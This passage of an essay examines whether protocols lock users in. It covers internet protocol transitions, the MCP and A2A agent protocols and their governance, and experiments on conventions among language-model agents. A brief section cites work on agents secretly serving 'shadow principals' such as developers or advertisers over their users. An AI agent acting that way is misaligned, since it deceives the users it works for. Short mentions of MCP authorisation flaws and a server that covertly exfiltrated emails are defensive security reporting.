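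They also accept that agents should respect usage limits, pay the same fees as other software and obey the permissions that websites set. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that interoperability is unavoidable, because a company that sets the permissions can refuse them to agents that help its customers leave. An agent that ignores the refusal may expose its user to legal trouble. Agents have made conversion much cheaper, but whether a dominant company can prevent it still depends largely on the law.

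### Lock-in to the supplier of the agent

Even if agents free people from particular websites, people could become dependent on the company that supplies their agent. Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, expect bargaining power to create this dependence. An agent that shops for millions of people can threaten to take their business elsewhere, so sellers offer it better terms. Those terms attract more users, which increases the agent's bargaining power. A rival with better technology but fewer users might never catch up.

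The agent can have power over a store without dominating any single market. Suppose it buys for 20% of flashlight customers, 15% of tomato customers and 10% of mug customers. If a large store sells all three products and refuses the agent's terms, it could lose a share of its trade in each. Agranat and Gal warn that competition law may miss this kind of power because each share looks too small to matter on its own.

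Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, point out that an agent can serve not only its user but also hidden beneficiaries, or "shadow principals": its developer, a platform or advertisers. A user who cannot tell why an agent recommended one shop over another will find it hard to judge whether a different agent would do better.

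Marro and Torr cite Agranat and Gal's argument and concede that lock-in may move from websites to agents. They call for agents that keep records of how they choose between services, and above all for open-source software and models that anyone can inspect. These measures address hidden favouritism well, but not unequal bargaining power. A small agent with open code would still get worse prices than a large one unless its users bargained together.

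Agranat and Gal were making a prediction about markets that had barely formed when they wrote. Their argument also doesn't depend on message formats, because the largest agent would have the same advantage even if every agent used the same protocol.

### Consequences for premise 3

Premise 3 looks weak for message protocols. A developer who prefers a new protocol loses little by switching alone, because they can still translate for partners that use the old one. Old protocols may stay in use for decades, as direct current did, but that need not stop anyone from using a better one.

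The premise holds up better where mistakes are serious. A hospital or a bank cannot rely on a translation that is usually right, and it may spend far more on testing a converter than an agent spends on writing it. Its partners also have to accept the converted messages. A single party in such a field could still find it cheaper to stay with the leading protocol.

Easy translation also gives developers less reason to agree on a common protocol. If their agents can handle several formats, they may tolerate occasional errors for years, as the railways tolerated their hoists, even if a single format would be better for all of them. This is a milder problem than lock-in to a bad protocol, because anyone who cares enough can leave. It also affects only requests and data, not whether to believe another agent's promises.

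## Replacing a standard already in use: internet protocols

Where no good converter exists, a new standard can replace an old one only if the existing users move. Internet engineers have often designed successors to protocols already in use and tried to get users to switch. One replacement took less than two years, while others remain incomplete after more than twenty. These cases directly test premise 3, that the burden of replacing a leading protocol outweighs the benefit for any single party.

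### From NCP to TCP/IP

The ARPANET, a research network of the US Defense Department, began operating in 1969. Its member computers, called hosts, exchanged data through a protocol named NCP. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) explains that NCP assumed a single uniform network. It could not handle the radio and satellite networks that the department was building in the early 1970s, which differed in packet size, delay and how they failed. Engineers began work on a replacement in 1973 and finished the specifications of TCP and IP, the pair usually called TCP/IP, in September 1981.

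The ARPANET was tiny by later standards. In *NCP/TCP Transition Plan*, Postel (1981) expected about 200 hosts at the start of 1982 and 250 by the end. The Defense Department controlled the network. It made TCP/IP its official standard in March 1982, according to the Internet Society's *Final report on TCP/IP migration in 1983* (2016). McKenzie (2020) recalls that the Defense Communications Agency told all ARPANET hosts to convert by 1 January 1983.

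Before that order, Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, had spent almost five years getting people to write versions of it for as many operating systems as possible. In *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* (Cerf, 2009), he says he began to push for a compulsory switch only after those versions existed. Each organisation then had to convert its own hosts, including their programs for remote login, file transfer and mail. The organisations therefore did most of the work, while much of the benefit went to the department and to people on the newer networks.

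During the transition, which the deadline was supposed to keep short, a host that ran only NCP could reach a host that ran only TCP/IP through a relay, a machine that ran both. A user fetched a file by copying it to the relay and then to their own machine. Postel estimated the burden on the relays by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts. If the first 200 hosts had split evenly between the two protocols, the figure would have been 100 × 100 = 10,000. Postel expected most hosts to run both protocols for a while, which would keep the figure below 4,000.

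The deadline needed a credible threat behind it. In November 1981, Postel answered a claim that there was no technical way to make sites give up NCP. His message, reprinted in Living Internet's *TCP/IP Internet Protocol*, said that the network's switching computers could simply discard all NCP traffic. The operators later proved this by shutting NCP off temporarily. Bulletin-board posts from Carnegie Mellon University, collected in self-issued.info's *Arpanet Protocol Thread*, announced a four-hour shut-off on 1 October 1982 and a two-day one from 13 December.

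Many sites were still not ready. On 23 December, Carnegie Mellon had TCP/IP working fully on its Unix machines but not at all on two of its other operating systems, and it had stable connections with only five other sites. *Who Talks TCP?* (Smallberg, 1982) measured progress across the network by trying to open a remote-login connection over TCP to every address in the official list. The table also includes Smallberg's surveys of 1 and 22 February 1983.

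| Date of survey | Addresses listed | Addresses that accepted a connection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 December 1982** | 315 | 83 | 26% |
| **1 February 1983** | 328 | 183 | 56% |
| **22 February 1983** | 325 | 190 | 58% |

These shares understate the number of converted hosts, since nearly a fifth of the addresses did not respond each time, perhaps because the machines were switched off. They also include addresses outside the ARPANET. btw.media's *The flag day that changed authority governance after TCP/IP cutover* counts only 200 ARPANET addresses among the 328 in the early February list. Even so, the share more than doubled in the eight weeks around the deadline and hardly changed in the next three weeks.

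Organisations that had missed the deadline could apply for an exemption if they explained why and gave a date for their conversion. In mid-January the network's managers published a list of 44 exempted addresses, most of which had to convert by 1 February. Andrew Malis, who had written the code that blocked NCP, recalls in an email (Malis 2020) that he spent New Year's Day turning NCP off for hosts without an exemption and taking calls from their unhappy managers. A few sites stayed off the network for up to three months, according to Living Internet, and McKenzie dates the end of the conversion to June 1983.

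Malis (2006) thinks NCP would have lasted much longer if nobody had enforced the switch. The December survey supports this view, because after a year's notice and with three weeks left, only about a quarter of the listed addresses accepted TCP connections. In Farrell and Saloner's model, doubt about whether others will follow can keep firms on an old standard. The Defense Department removed that doubt. A host that stayed on NCP would soon have had no other hosts to communicate with, whatever the other sites preferred.

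### TCP/IP against OSI

Within a few years, TCP/IP faced a rival with more powerful backers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and an international committee for telephone standards were developing a set of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Its supporters included the European Community, national telephone administrations, and large computer makers such as IBM and DEC.

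Bucknall and colleagues attribute OSI's defeat partly to how its designers worked. National delegations spent years negotiating complete specifications before anyone had built products to test them. Reconciling so many interests made the specifications extremely complex, and manufacturers struggled to build products that worked together. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has developed the internet's protocols since 1986, expected each proposal to come with a working implementation and revised its specifications as people used them. David Clark, one of its leaders, described its approach in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code".

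TCP/IP also had a growing number of users in universities and research laboratories. By the early 1990s, many of the committees working on OSI were corresponding by email over TCP/IP. The World Wide Web then brought in so many new users that replacing TCP/IP became practically impossible, and the American and European requirements to use OSI faded. A few parts of OSI survived, notably the X.509 format for digital certificates, which is still essential to internet security.

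Thaler and Aboba (2008) stress the role of free software in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* The Defense Department's research agency had paid for a version of TCP/IP for BSD, a Unix operating system with openly available code. The free code let newcomers adopt TCP/IP without first having to build it, as JVC's finished recorders had done for VHS.

Governments failed to impose OSI, although one government department had imposed TCP/IP a few years earlier. They probably failed because nobody could turn TCP/IP off. A government could tell its own agencies what to buy, but it did not run the networks of universities and companies in other countries. A company that ignored OSI could still reach everyone it wanted to.

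Thaler and Aboba concluded that technical quality mattered little to the early success of most of the protocols they studied. They were writing for the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's senior technical body, so they had no obvious reason to play down the quality of the IETF's protocols. In their view, IPX, a protocol from the software company Novell, was initially better than TCP/IP in many ways. They do not say the same about OSI, and its complexity counts against it, since a communication protocol is of little use if different manufacturers cannot implement it.

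TCP/IP may still have been the better choice at the time, even compared with IPX. Novell restricted the use of IPX and did not publish its code or an open specification, so other developers could not freely build on it. A well-engineered protocol with those restrictions may serve most users worse than a plainer one that anybody can copy.

The clearest weakness of TCP/IP is security. Its designers worked in a small community of researchers who trusted one another. In the late 1980s, Steve Bellovin showed that a computer could not verify where a packet of data came from, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted machine and run commands on another. In November 1988, a self-copying program written by a student, Robert Morris, disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those on the internet.

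Thaler and Aboba found that security flaws seldom hold back a new protocol, because attackers take little interest until many people use it. The first users therefore have little reason to choose a safer design. This strengthens premise 4, that an early leader may be worse than an available alternative.

### Four slow upgrades

Many later improvements to the internet's protocols have spread far more slowly than TCP/IP did in 1983. Bucknall and colleagues discuss four of them and give the adoption figures in the table.

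| Upgrade | What it adds | Who bears the cost | Who gains most | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IPv6** (1998) | Many more addresses | Internet providers and websites | Growing networks that need addresses | About half of users in 2026 |
| **HTTPS** (2000) | Encrypted web pages | Websites | Their visitors | Still not the default on half of the most popular sites in 2017, but widespread since |
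| **DNSSEC** (2005) | Proof that a website's address is genuine | Owners of domain names and lookup services | People whom an attacker would send to a false address | Below 10% in 2026 |
| **RPKI** | Proof of which network may announce which addresses | Network operators | Networks whose traffic others could divert | Only recently 50% |

IPv6 exists because IPv4, the version of IP that the ARPANET adopted, allows only about 4 billion addresses, too few for the internet. A device that has only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. IETF engineers therefore recommended that computers support both, and expected to retire IPv4 quietly once every computer had IPv6. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) describes what went wrong with this plan.

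A company gained almost nothing by adding IPv6. Suppose it gets 10 points for reaching everyone on the internet, and loses 1 point for running one protocol or 1.5 for running both. If it keeps only IPv4, it ends up with 9 points. If it adds IPv6, it reaches the same people and ends up with 8.5. If it runs only IPv6 when half of its partners have added IPv6, it reaches only that half and ends up with 5 − 1 = 4. Even after all its partners have added IPv6, dropping IPv4 gives it only 9 points, the same as if it had kept only IPv4 all along.

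Supporting both protocols removed the risk of adopting IPv6, but also most of the benefit. The shortage of IPv4 addresses encourages adoption less than one might expect, because a company that runs both protocols still needs IPv4 addresses. Some operators get around this by running only IPv6 on their own machines and using a converter at the edge of the network to reach systems that use only IPv4.

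Companies that ran short of addresses also had an easier remedy in network address translation (NAT), which lets all the devices in a home or office share one IPv4 address. Anybody could install it without asking anyone else, and it worked at once. NAT broke some applications, but engineers found workarounds, which made IPv6 even less urgent. Thaler adds that some early advocates of IPv6 damaged its credibility by exaggerating its benefits, for example by predicting that addresses would run out years earlier than they did.

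South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives to speed up the move, and Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support IPv6, but few of these measures had much effect. Deployment did not rise substantially until a few years after several regions had run out of new IPv4 addresses. The keenest adopters were organisations still growing fast.

Companies also feared that customers with faulty IPv6 connections would blame a website that had enabled IPv6 and go to a competitor. The Internet Society, a non-profit, addressed this fear by getting competitors to enable IPv6 together for a trial called World IPv6 Day. The companies had planned to switch it off afterwards, but some found no problems and left it on. At a later event, World IPv6 Launch, websites enabled it permanently and large internet providers aimed to offer it to at least 1% of their customers. Thaler credits these events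 with an increase in use, though address shortages were also pushing companies to adopt IPv6.

The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. DNSSEC lets the owner of a name sign the system's answer so that a lookup service can detect a forgery. This works only if the owner signs and the lookup service checks the signature, so the benefit to each side depends on how many on the other side have adopted DNSSEC. If a tenth of names had signatures and a fifth of lookups included a check, DNSSEC would protect about 2% of lookups. An owner who signed a name would protect one visitor in five, and a lookup service that began to check would protect its users on one name in ten.

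Dual support again removes the pressure to switch. As long as most domain names are unsigned, lookup services have to accept unsigned answers, so owners who don't sign their names lose no visitors.

RPKI protects the system through which networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. Networks originally accepted these announcements without checking them, so one network could claim another's addresses and receive its traffic. RPKI provides signed records of which networks may announce which addresses. As with DNSSEC, an operator who publishes a record relies on other networks to check it.

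RPKI has nonetheless reached about half of its potential coverage. This may be because far fewer organisations run networks than own domain names, and because a large carrier protects many customers when it starts checking routes. But the adoption figures for RPKI and DNSSEC measure different things, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

### What finally spread HTTPS

Browsers fetch web pages through a protocol called HTTP. It had no encryption, so anyone between a visitor and a website could read or alter a page. The IETF specified the encrypted version, HTTPS, in 2000. For years, mostly sites that handled payments used it, because the card industry required it.

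A website could adopt HTTPS alone, so HTTPS did not face the same obstacle as DNSSEC. A site that switched kept its visitors, because browsers could open both HTTP and HTTPS pages, and it protected them from the first day, whatever other sites did. HTTPS is therefore a poor example of lock-in, although it spread as slowly as if lock-in had held it back.

Website owners had to pay for protection that mostly benefited their visitors. They needed a certificate, a signed file that confirms which website an encryption key belongs to. Certificates were expensive, and researchers called the installation "notoriously difficult". Owners lost little by leaving their sites unencrypted, because browsers still opened the pages without a warning.

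Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS common. The service Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically, which removed most of the cost. Browser makers began warning people who opened an unencrypted site, so site owners who didn't switch risked losing visitors. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

The three changes came close together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The government's order cannot have been enough alone, since it covered only federal sites, and half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default in 2017. The other two changes probably reinforced each other. If certificates had stayed expensive, many small sites would have kept using HTTP despite the warnings. Free certificates gave owners no reason to switch if visitors never noticed the difference.

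### When premise 3 holds

A formula shows how these cases are related. Suppose switching to a new protocol costs a party c. The party gains b whatever others do, and a further gp if a share p of its partners have already switched. Switching is worthwhile if b + gp is greater than c. For example, if c = 4, b = 1 and g = 10, the party will wait until more than 30% of its partners have switched. For the first party p is zero, so premise 3 holds at the start whenever b is less than c.

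NAT spread quickly because its benefit to a single user exceeded its cost. WEP, the first encryption standard for wireless networks, also spread quickly despite its faulty design, because the owner of a network could turn it on without waiting for other networks and had no alternative. Let's Encrypt reduced the cost of encryption for websites, while browser warnings increased its benefit. Bitcoin's designers increased the benefit to the first users by giving them larger rewards than later ones.

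With IPv6, g was close to zero. Dual support already let adopters reach everyone, so having more partners switch first would have made little difference to a company. World IPv6 Day instead changed c, by reducing the risk that a company would lose customers to its competitors.

The number of independent decision-makers seems to matter more than the number of machines. Postel's 250 hosts were few enough to switch using a deadline and a list of exemptions, while Thaler considers a single changeover date impractical for the modern internet. But a few companies can switch many machines to a new protocol if they control the default settings.

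Thaler's example is Explicit Congestion Notification, a method by which a router marks data to warn of congestion instead of discarding it. It helps only if both ends of a connection and the routers between them support it, and early attempts to use it in the 2000s crashed some home routers. In the late 2000s, the makers of Linux and Windows set their server software to use the method when the other side requested it, but not to request it themselves, which carried almost no risk. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 30% in 2012 and 65% in late 2014, and few of their owners needed to make a decision.

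Backward compatibility can also make premise 3 false by letting users switch at different times without losing contact. Thaler mentions HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP whose designers never meant to retire the previous one. It packages messages differently but keeps their meaning. According to Thaler, translators often handle differences in format perfectly but almost never handle differences in meaning. The copy-only program and FairBot differ in meaning, since they have different rules for choosing which partners to cooperate with.

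Compatibility with an old protocol weakens an upgrade meant to improve security. If two computers support both a weak and a strong protocol, an attacker can pretend not to understand the strong one and make them use the weak one. The upgrade may therefore not bring its full benefit until people stop accepting the old protocol, but a single party that does so cuts itself off from everyone who still relies on it. A long period of supporting both makes the old protocol harder to abandon, because its use may keep spreading in the meantime.

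Premise 3 is therefore most likely to hold in a large network with many independent decision-makers, where a new protocol is incompatible with the old one or mostly benefits people other than those who pay for it. The premise fails if the first adopter gains enough from switching alone. Even where it holds, an authority that can switch off the old protocol can force a move, as the Defense Department did, and a few suppliers can sometimes switch on their users' behalf. Where nobody had such power, upgrades were slow but did not always stop. IPv6 took 28 years to reach about half of internet users, and during that time hardly any company had a good reason to adopt it first.

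## Protocols for AI agents since 2024

MCP and A2A, the two main message protocols for AI agents, are so new that companies are still adopting them, whereas the internet's engineers were trying to replace protocols people had relied on for years. The short history of MCP and A2A shows how fast a standard can spread among agents and how hard it is for its designers to change afterwards.

### One exchange in each protocol

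The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application, called the client, to programs called servers, which offer tools such as a search engine or a calendar. For example, if a user asks an assistant for documents about otters, the client requests a list of the server's tools, and the language model picks one named "search". The client then sends a tool call with that name and the word "otters", and the server runs the search and returns the results.

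Until July 2026, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client had to send the server its protocol version and details before making any other request. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that the server could then issue a session number, which the client had to repeat in every later request. Now every request includes the protocol version and client details, so this initial step is unnecessary.

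A2A (Agent2Agent) lets one agent hand work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) gives the example of a planning agent that needs a toll-free route from Mountain View to San Francisco's airport. The planning agent downloads the route agent's "agent card", a file at a fixed web address that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. It then sends its request in ordinary English. The route agent opens a task, reports when the task's status changes from "submitted" to "working" to "completed", and returns the route. It can also ask for more information, pause until someone authorises a step, or reject the task.

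The planning agent never sees the route agent's model, memory or tools. A2A is designed for agents that are opaque to one another in this way. The route agent might use MCP to consult a map service, but the planner would not see this.

### The sequence of events

The following dates come from Ghumare and from Bucknall and colleagues.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **November 2024** | Anthropic releases MCP |
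| **March 2025** | OpenAI adopts MCP across its products; IBM releases the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) |
| **April 2025** | Google releases A2A |
| **June 2025** | Google donates A2A to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects |
| **August 2025** | ACP merges into A2A |
| **December 2025** | Anthropic donates MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation |
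| **March 2026** | A2A reaches version 1.0 |
| **July 2026** | A new MCP specification breaks compatibility with earlier ones |
| **August 2026** | A2A joins the Agentic AI Foundation |

OpenAI adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developed by its competitor Anthropic, within four months of its release. Before MCP, each agent might need a separate integration for each tool, so 10 agents and 100 tools could require 1,000 integrations. With a shared protocol, each agent and tool only has to implement the protocol once, for a total of 110 implementations. OpenAI's adoption gave its customers access to tools that developers had built for Anthropic's models, and let those developers reach OpenAI's customers.

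### Adoption figures and their limits

Bucknall and colleagues cite Stein's count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, 15 months after MCP launched. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. But an MCP server is a small program that may have no users, whereas an early internet host was usually a computer that many people shared.

The protocol's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code developers use to build clients and servers. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. These figures overstate the number of users because automated systems download the same package again whenever they rebuild a program. Anthropic's own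 directory, which millions of people use every day, lists over 950 servers. That is less than 1.4% of Stein's count, but it is probably a better guide to how many servers have many users.

A2A's adoption is usually measured by its number of supporters. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) mentions over 150 organisations and production use in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms, but doesn't give the number of tasks that agents exchange. An organisation can support a protocol with little effort and hardly use it.

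None of these figures measures how often agents from different organisations work together. MCP can spread widely even if they never do, since a company can use it to connect its own assistant to its own database.

### Whether there was a standards war

MCP and A2A serve different purposes, and a developer may want both, so they have not been in a standards war in Shapiro and Varian's sense. ACP and A2A did compete, because both let agents communicate and share work. IBM released ACP a month before A2A came out, but the two merged before either had a large installed base.

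The companies behind these protocols had less reason to fight than Sony and JVC. They give the specifications away and earn their money from models and cloud services, which are worth more to customers when they work with everything else. Merging protocols also saved some of the work a sponsor would have lost if a rival's protocol had won.

In *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) described the field as still fragmented in September 2025 and complained that leading companies were duplicating one another's work. They also described two much older agent languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, which had formal rules for requests, negotiation and commitments but lacked a way to find and identify agents across the internet. Despite their early start and richer rules, both languages remained largely research prototypes and did not become standards.

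MCP and A2A may still come to compete. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists long-running work and agent identity among MCP's priorities, including agents that delegate narrower authority to sub-agents. An MCP server can already answer a tool call with a reference to an unfinished task, which the client can then check, update or cancel, much like an A2A task. A developer could put an agent behind an MCP server and delegate work to it without using A2A, and MCP's larger installed base would be a reason to do so. However, the same foundation now hosts both protocols, which gives their maintainers a convenient place to agree on a boundary.

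### How hard the protocols are to change

The best evidence of lock-in concerns how clients register with servers that hold private data. In March 2025 MCP's designers adopted Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), which lets a client register on the spot with a server it has never used. Many server developers lacked the expertise to implement it safely. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and others, who tested remote servers that used authorisation and found a DCR-related flaw in 96.6% of them. Some of these flaws let attackers intercept the codes that grant access.

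The November 2025 specification introduced a safer method, in which the client gives a web address as its identity and the server fetches the client's details from there. The designers kept DCR as a fallback for older software. They formally deprecated it in July 2026, but it still works, and their rules now require at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced on 11 November that new specifications will normally appear in March and September. The first regular release that could drop DCR is therefore due on 28 September 2027, 22 months after its replacement appeared. That delay is short compared with IPv6's.

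A second case involves local servers, which run on the user's computer. The client starts one by passing a command from its configuration file to the operating system. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security pointed out that MCP's official SDKs do not check this command, so an attacker who can alter the file can run any program. One proposed safeguard would have let clients start only verified servers that came with a manifest, a file describing the program. Bucknall and colleagues note that this would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published a manifest.

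Anthropic rejected the criticism on other grounds, replying that MCP's security model assumes a trustworthy configuration file and that developers of client applications are responsible for protecting it. The company might have given the same answer if MCP had had only ten servers, so the case shows how hard MCP had become to change, but not that this difficulty prevented a change. Bucknall and colleagues say that they have not established a security deficit in MCP, only the conditions for one.

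The specification of 28 July 2026, which abolished sessions, contrasts with these two cases. A large service runs many copies of its server. Under the old rules, each client's requests had to return to the copy that had issued its session number, unless all the copies shared a record of sessions. Under the new rules, any copy can answer any request. The change forced developers who relied on session numbers to rewrite their software, and the trade publication PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* reported on the resulting work in advertising technology.

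A2A changed just as abruptly. Ghumare writes that version 1.0 broke every program written to read version 0.3 messages. For example, the status "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING". The JavaScript SDK took four months to support the new version. In the meantime, an agent could list support for both versions on its card, and a client that named no version would get version 0.3.

MCP's designers improved the protocol despite an installed base of tens of thousands of servers. These changes do not show how many developers have moved to the new version, and a specification can change much faster than the software in use. They also do not show that an outsider could displace MCP. A developer who updates to the next version follows the protocol's own maintainers and can use their SDKs, while one who switches to a rival must first persuade partners to switch too, or have agents translate between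 the two protocols.

Who benefits may explain the difference between the cases. Server operators had asked for the end of sessions because it made their services cheaper and more reliable to run, so those who did the work also benefited from it. A safer registration method mostly protects users whose access codes might otherwise be stolen, much as HTTPS mostly protected visitors to websites. If this explanation is right, premise 3 of the lock-in argument is weak for improvements that benefit those who implement them and stronger for security improvements.

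The protocol may also become harder to change. The release-candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) acknowledges the break in compatibility and says, "We don't intend for that to be the norm." The twelve-month rule protects developers from sudden changes, but it also keeps flawed features in use for longer.

### Control of the specification

Developers follow the official specification voluntarily, so whoever can edit it can influence all of them. Bucknall and colleagues examined who holds this power. The Agentic AI Foundation's charter allows at most eight top-tier members, and the same eight companies have held those seats since the foundation's launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. Second-tier members share one board seat, and the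 lower tiers have none.

For the first three years, any top-tier member that has contributed a project can veto changes to the charter, an increase in the number of top-tier seats or the admission of new projects. Bucknall and colleagues identify Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as having this power. A2A, a possible rival to MCP, was admitted, so none of the three vetoed it, but any of them could veto a later rival.

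MCP's two lead maintainers hold ultimate authority for life, and only they can propose changes to the project's governance. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, a committee of ten randomly chosen contributors appoints most of the leaders, usually for two years, and contributors can start a process to remove them.

Defenders of MCP's arrangement can reply that a fast-growing project needs a few people with a coherent plan. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated control might be necessary for security, since leaders can impose a safeguard that volunteers would argue over for years. The July release gives this reply some support, because a small group pushed through a disruptive change that operators wanted. But leaders with this much control can also refuse a safeguard that would hurt their employers. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that anyone has abused this power, but they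 worry that outsiders would have no way to remove a leader who did.

Unhappy developers could copy the specification and start a rival project, but they would have trouble finding backers because most of the obvious ones already support MCP through the foundation.

Governments have so far worked alongside the companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and has supported a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation and a request for comments on agent security. The institute works with the protocols that industry has built, which may help it avoid the failure of the governments that backed OSI. The International Telecommunication Union and a Chinese state academy have begun writing their own agent standards.

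### What the specifications leave open

Suppose the planning agent has never dealt with the company that runs the route agent. The route agent's card may carry a digital signature, which confirms that the card came from the internet domain it names and that nobody has altered it. A2A has no rule for deciding whether the organisation behind the signature deserves the work, and Ghumare stresses that the planner's developer must still make that decision.

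The same gap affects the route agent, which receives the call. A2A requires it to check every caller's permissions, but the specification leaves the limits of those permissions to "each agent's authorization model". The phrase appears in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a guide from a project that builds identity tools for agents. If the route agent pauses to ask for permission, A2A's current draft does not define what that permission covers, how long it lasts or how someone can withdraw it. The agent may also reject a task, but A2A does not define when it should. AGNTCY has an interest in pointing out gaps that its own tools could fill, but the passages it quotes from the specification are explicit.

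MCP's specification requires users to understand and consent to all access to their data. Soria Parra and Delimarsky want a standard way for servers to recognise and trust agents that act while their users are absent, but in August 2026 they listed this as future work.

Even an agent that could reliably identify other parties would not know which ones to trust. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that behaved well for 15 versions and then began secretly sending copies of users' emails to an outside address. An agent that cooperated with any server with a clean record would have cooperated with this one.

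A2A's design also makes some cooperation protocols harder to use than others. FairBot has to read its partner's program, but one stated aim of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is to let agents work together without access to each other's internal state. Developers could write an extension for sending source code, but the recipient would need proof that the agent was actually running that code. Signed cards are already available, so the first cooperation protocols to spread among A2A agents will probably depend on who runs an agent rather than on what its program would do.

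## Experiments on conventions among AI agents

Companies chose MCP and A2A, but agents can also form conventions without a developer deciding for them. A convention is one of several workable ways of acting that everyone follows because everyone else does. Researchers have had groups of language models form conventions, then tried to overturn them. These experiments bear on premise 2 of the lock-in argument, that timing and chance partly decide which protocol leads early, and on premise 3, that any single party loses more than it gains by replacing the leader.

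### The naming game

Experiments on conventions among AI agents usually use the naming game. In the original version, simple programs interact in random pairs to agree on a name for an object. One program sends the other a name from its list. If the receiver's list already includes that name, both programs delete all their other names. Otherwise, the receiver adds it to its list. Each program has data only from its own interactions, yet the whole population ends up with one name.

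In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) adapted the game for three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A typical group consisted of 24 copies of one model. In each encounter, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its last five encounters in its prompt, along with an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt described a game with one partner and never mentioned a group, so the agents had no reason to aim for a letter that everyone would use.

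All four models nevertheless settled on a shared letter. Several letters were about equally common at first, and then one took over. Three of the models had a shared letter by round 15, after an average of at most about 30 encounters per agent. The oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 copies of Llama 3 agreed at a similar speed.

### A group bias without individual bias

A version of the experiment with only two letters, Q and M, shows that a group can favour one of them even if its members do not. In 10,000 first moves made with an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 5,079 times, which is consistent with an even chance of choosing either letter. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M.

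The bias comes from how agents respond to experience. Llama 3.1 repeated a letter that had just produced a match 99.4% of the time, and changed letters after a mismatch 97.3% of the time. If both agents always changed after a mismatch, they would swap letters and neither letter would gain users. But agents sometimes kept their letter after a mismatch, and these exceptions favoured M. An agent that had matched on Q and then met an M-user changed to M 93.6% of the time, while an agent that had matched on M and then met a Q-user changed to Q only 84.1% of the time. When two such agents met, the expected number of M-users among them rose from 1 to 0.936 + 0.159 = 1.095, a small gain that recurs at every such meeting.

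M and Q were equally good, like the technologies in Arthur's model, but chance had much less influence on which one the Llama groups chose. Chance may have mattered more for Claude, whose groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs. Forty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The results also depended on the pair of letters. Llama 3 groups always chose M over Q but chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs.

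These results complicate premise 2. An early lead can come from a bias that is unrelated to a protocol's merit but would favour the same protocol again if history were repeated. A developer could not find this bias by testing one agent's first choice.

### Overturning a convention

Once a group shares a letter, an agent that switches alone loses 50 points at every meeting instead of gaining 100. Premise 3 therefore holds by design. To test whether a convention could still be overturned, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always used the other letter regardless of the outcome. The table shows the smallest number of committed agents that converted the whole group.

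| Model | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 70B** | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups that began with Q moved to M without any committed agents. In every Llama model, the letter that groups tended to choose was also harder to overturn. The models are only roughly comparable, because the Llama 3 groups were twice as large, their agents remembered three encounters instead of five, and each of their thresholds is based on three runs instead of ten.

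The design follows an experiment with people that Baronchelli also worked on. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Randomly paired participants named a pictured face and earned money if they typed the same name. After each group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began to insist on another. Minorities of up to 21% failed, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name in the final round. Minorities of 25% or more won over at least 72% of the others. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

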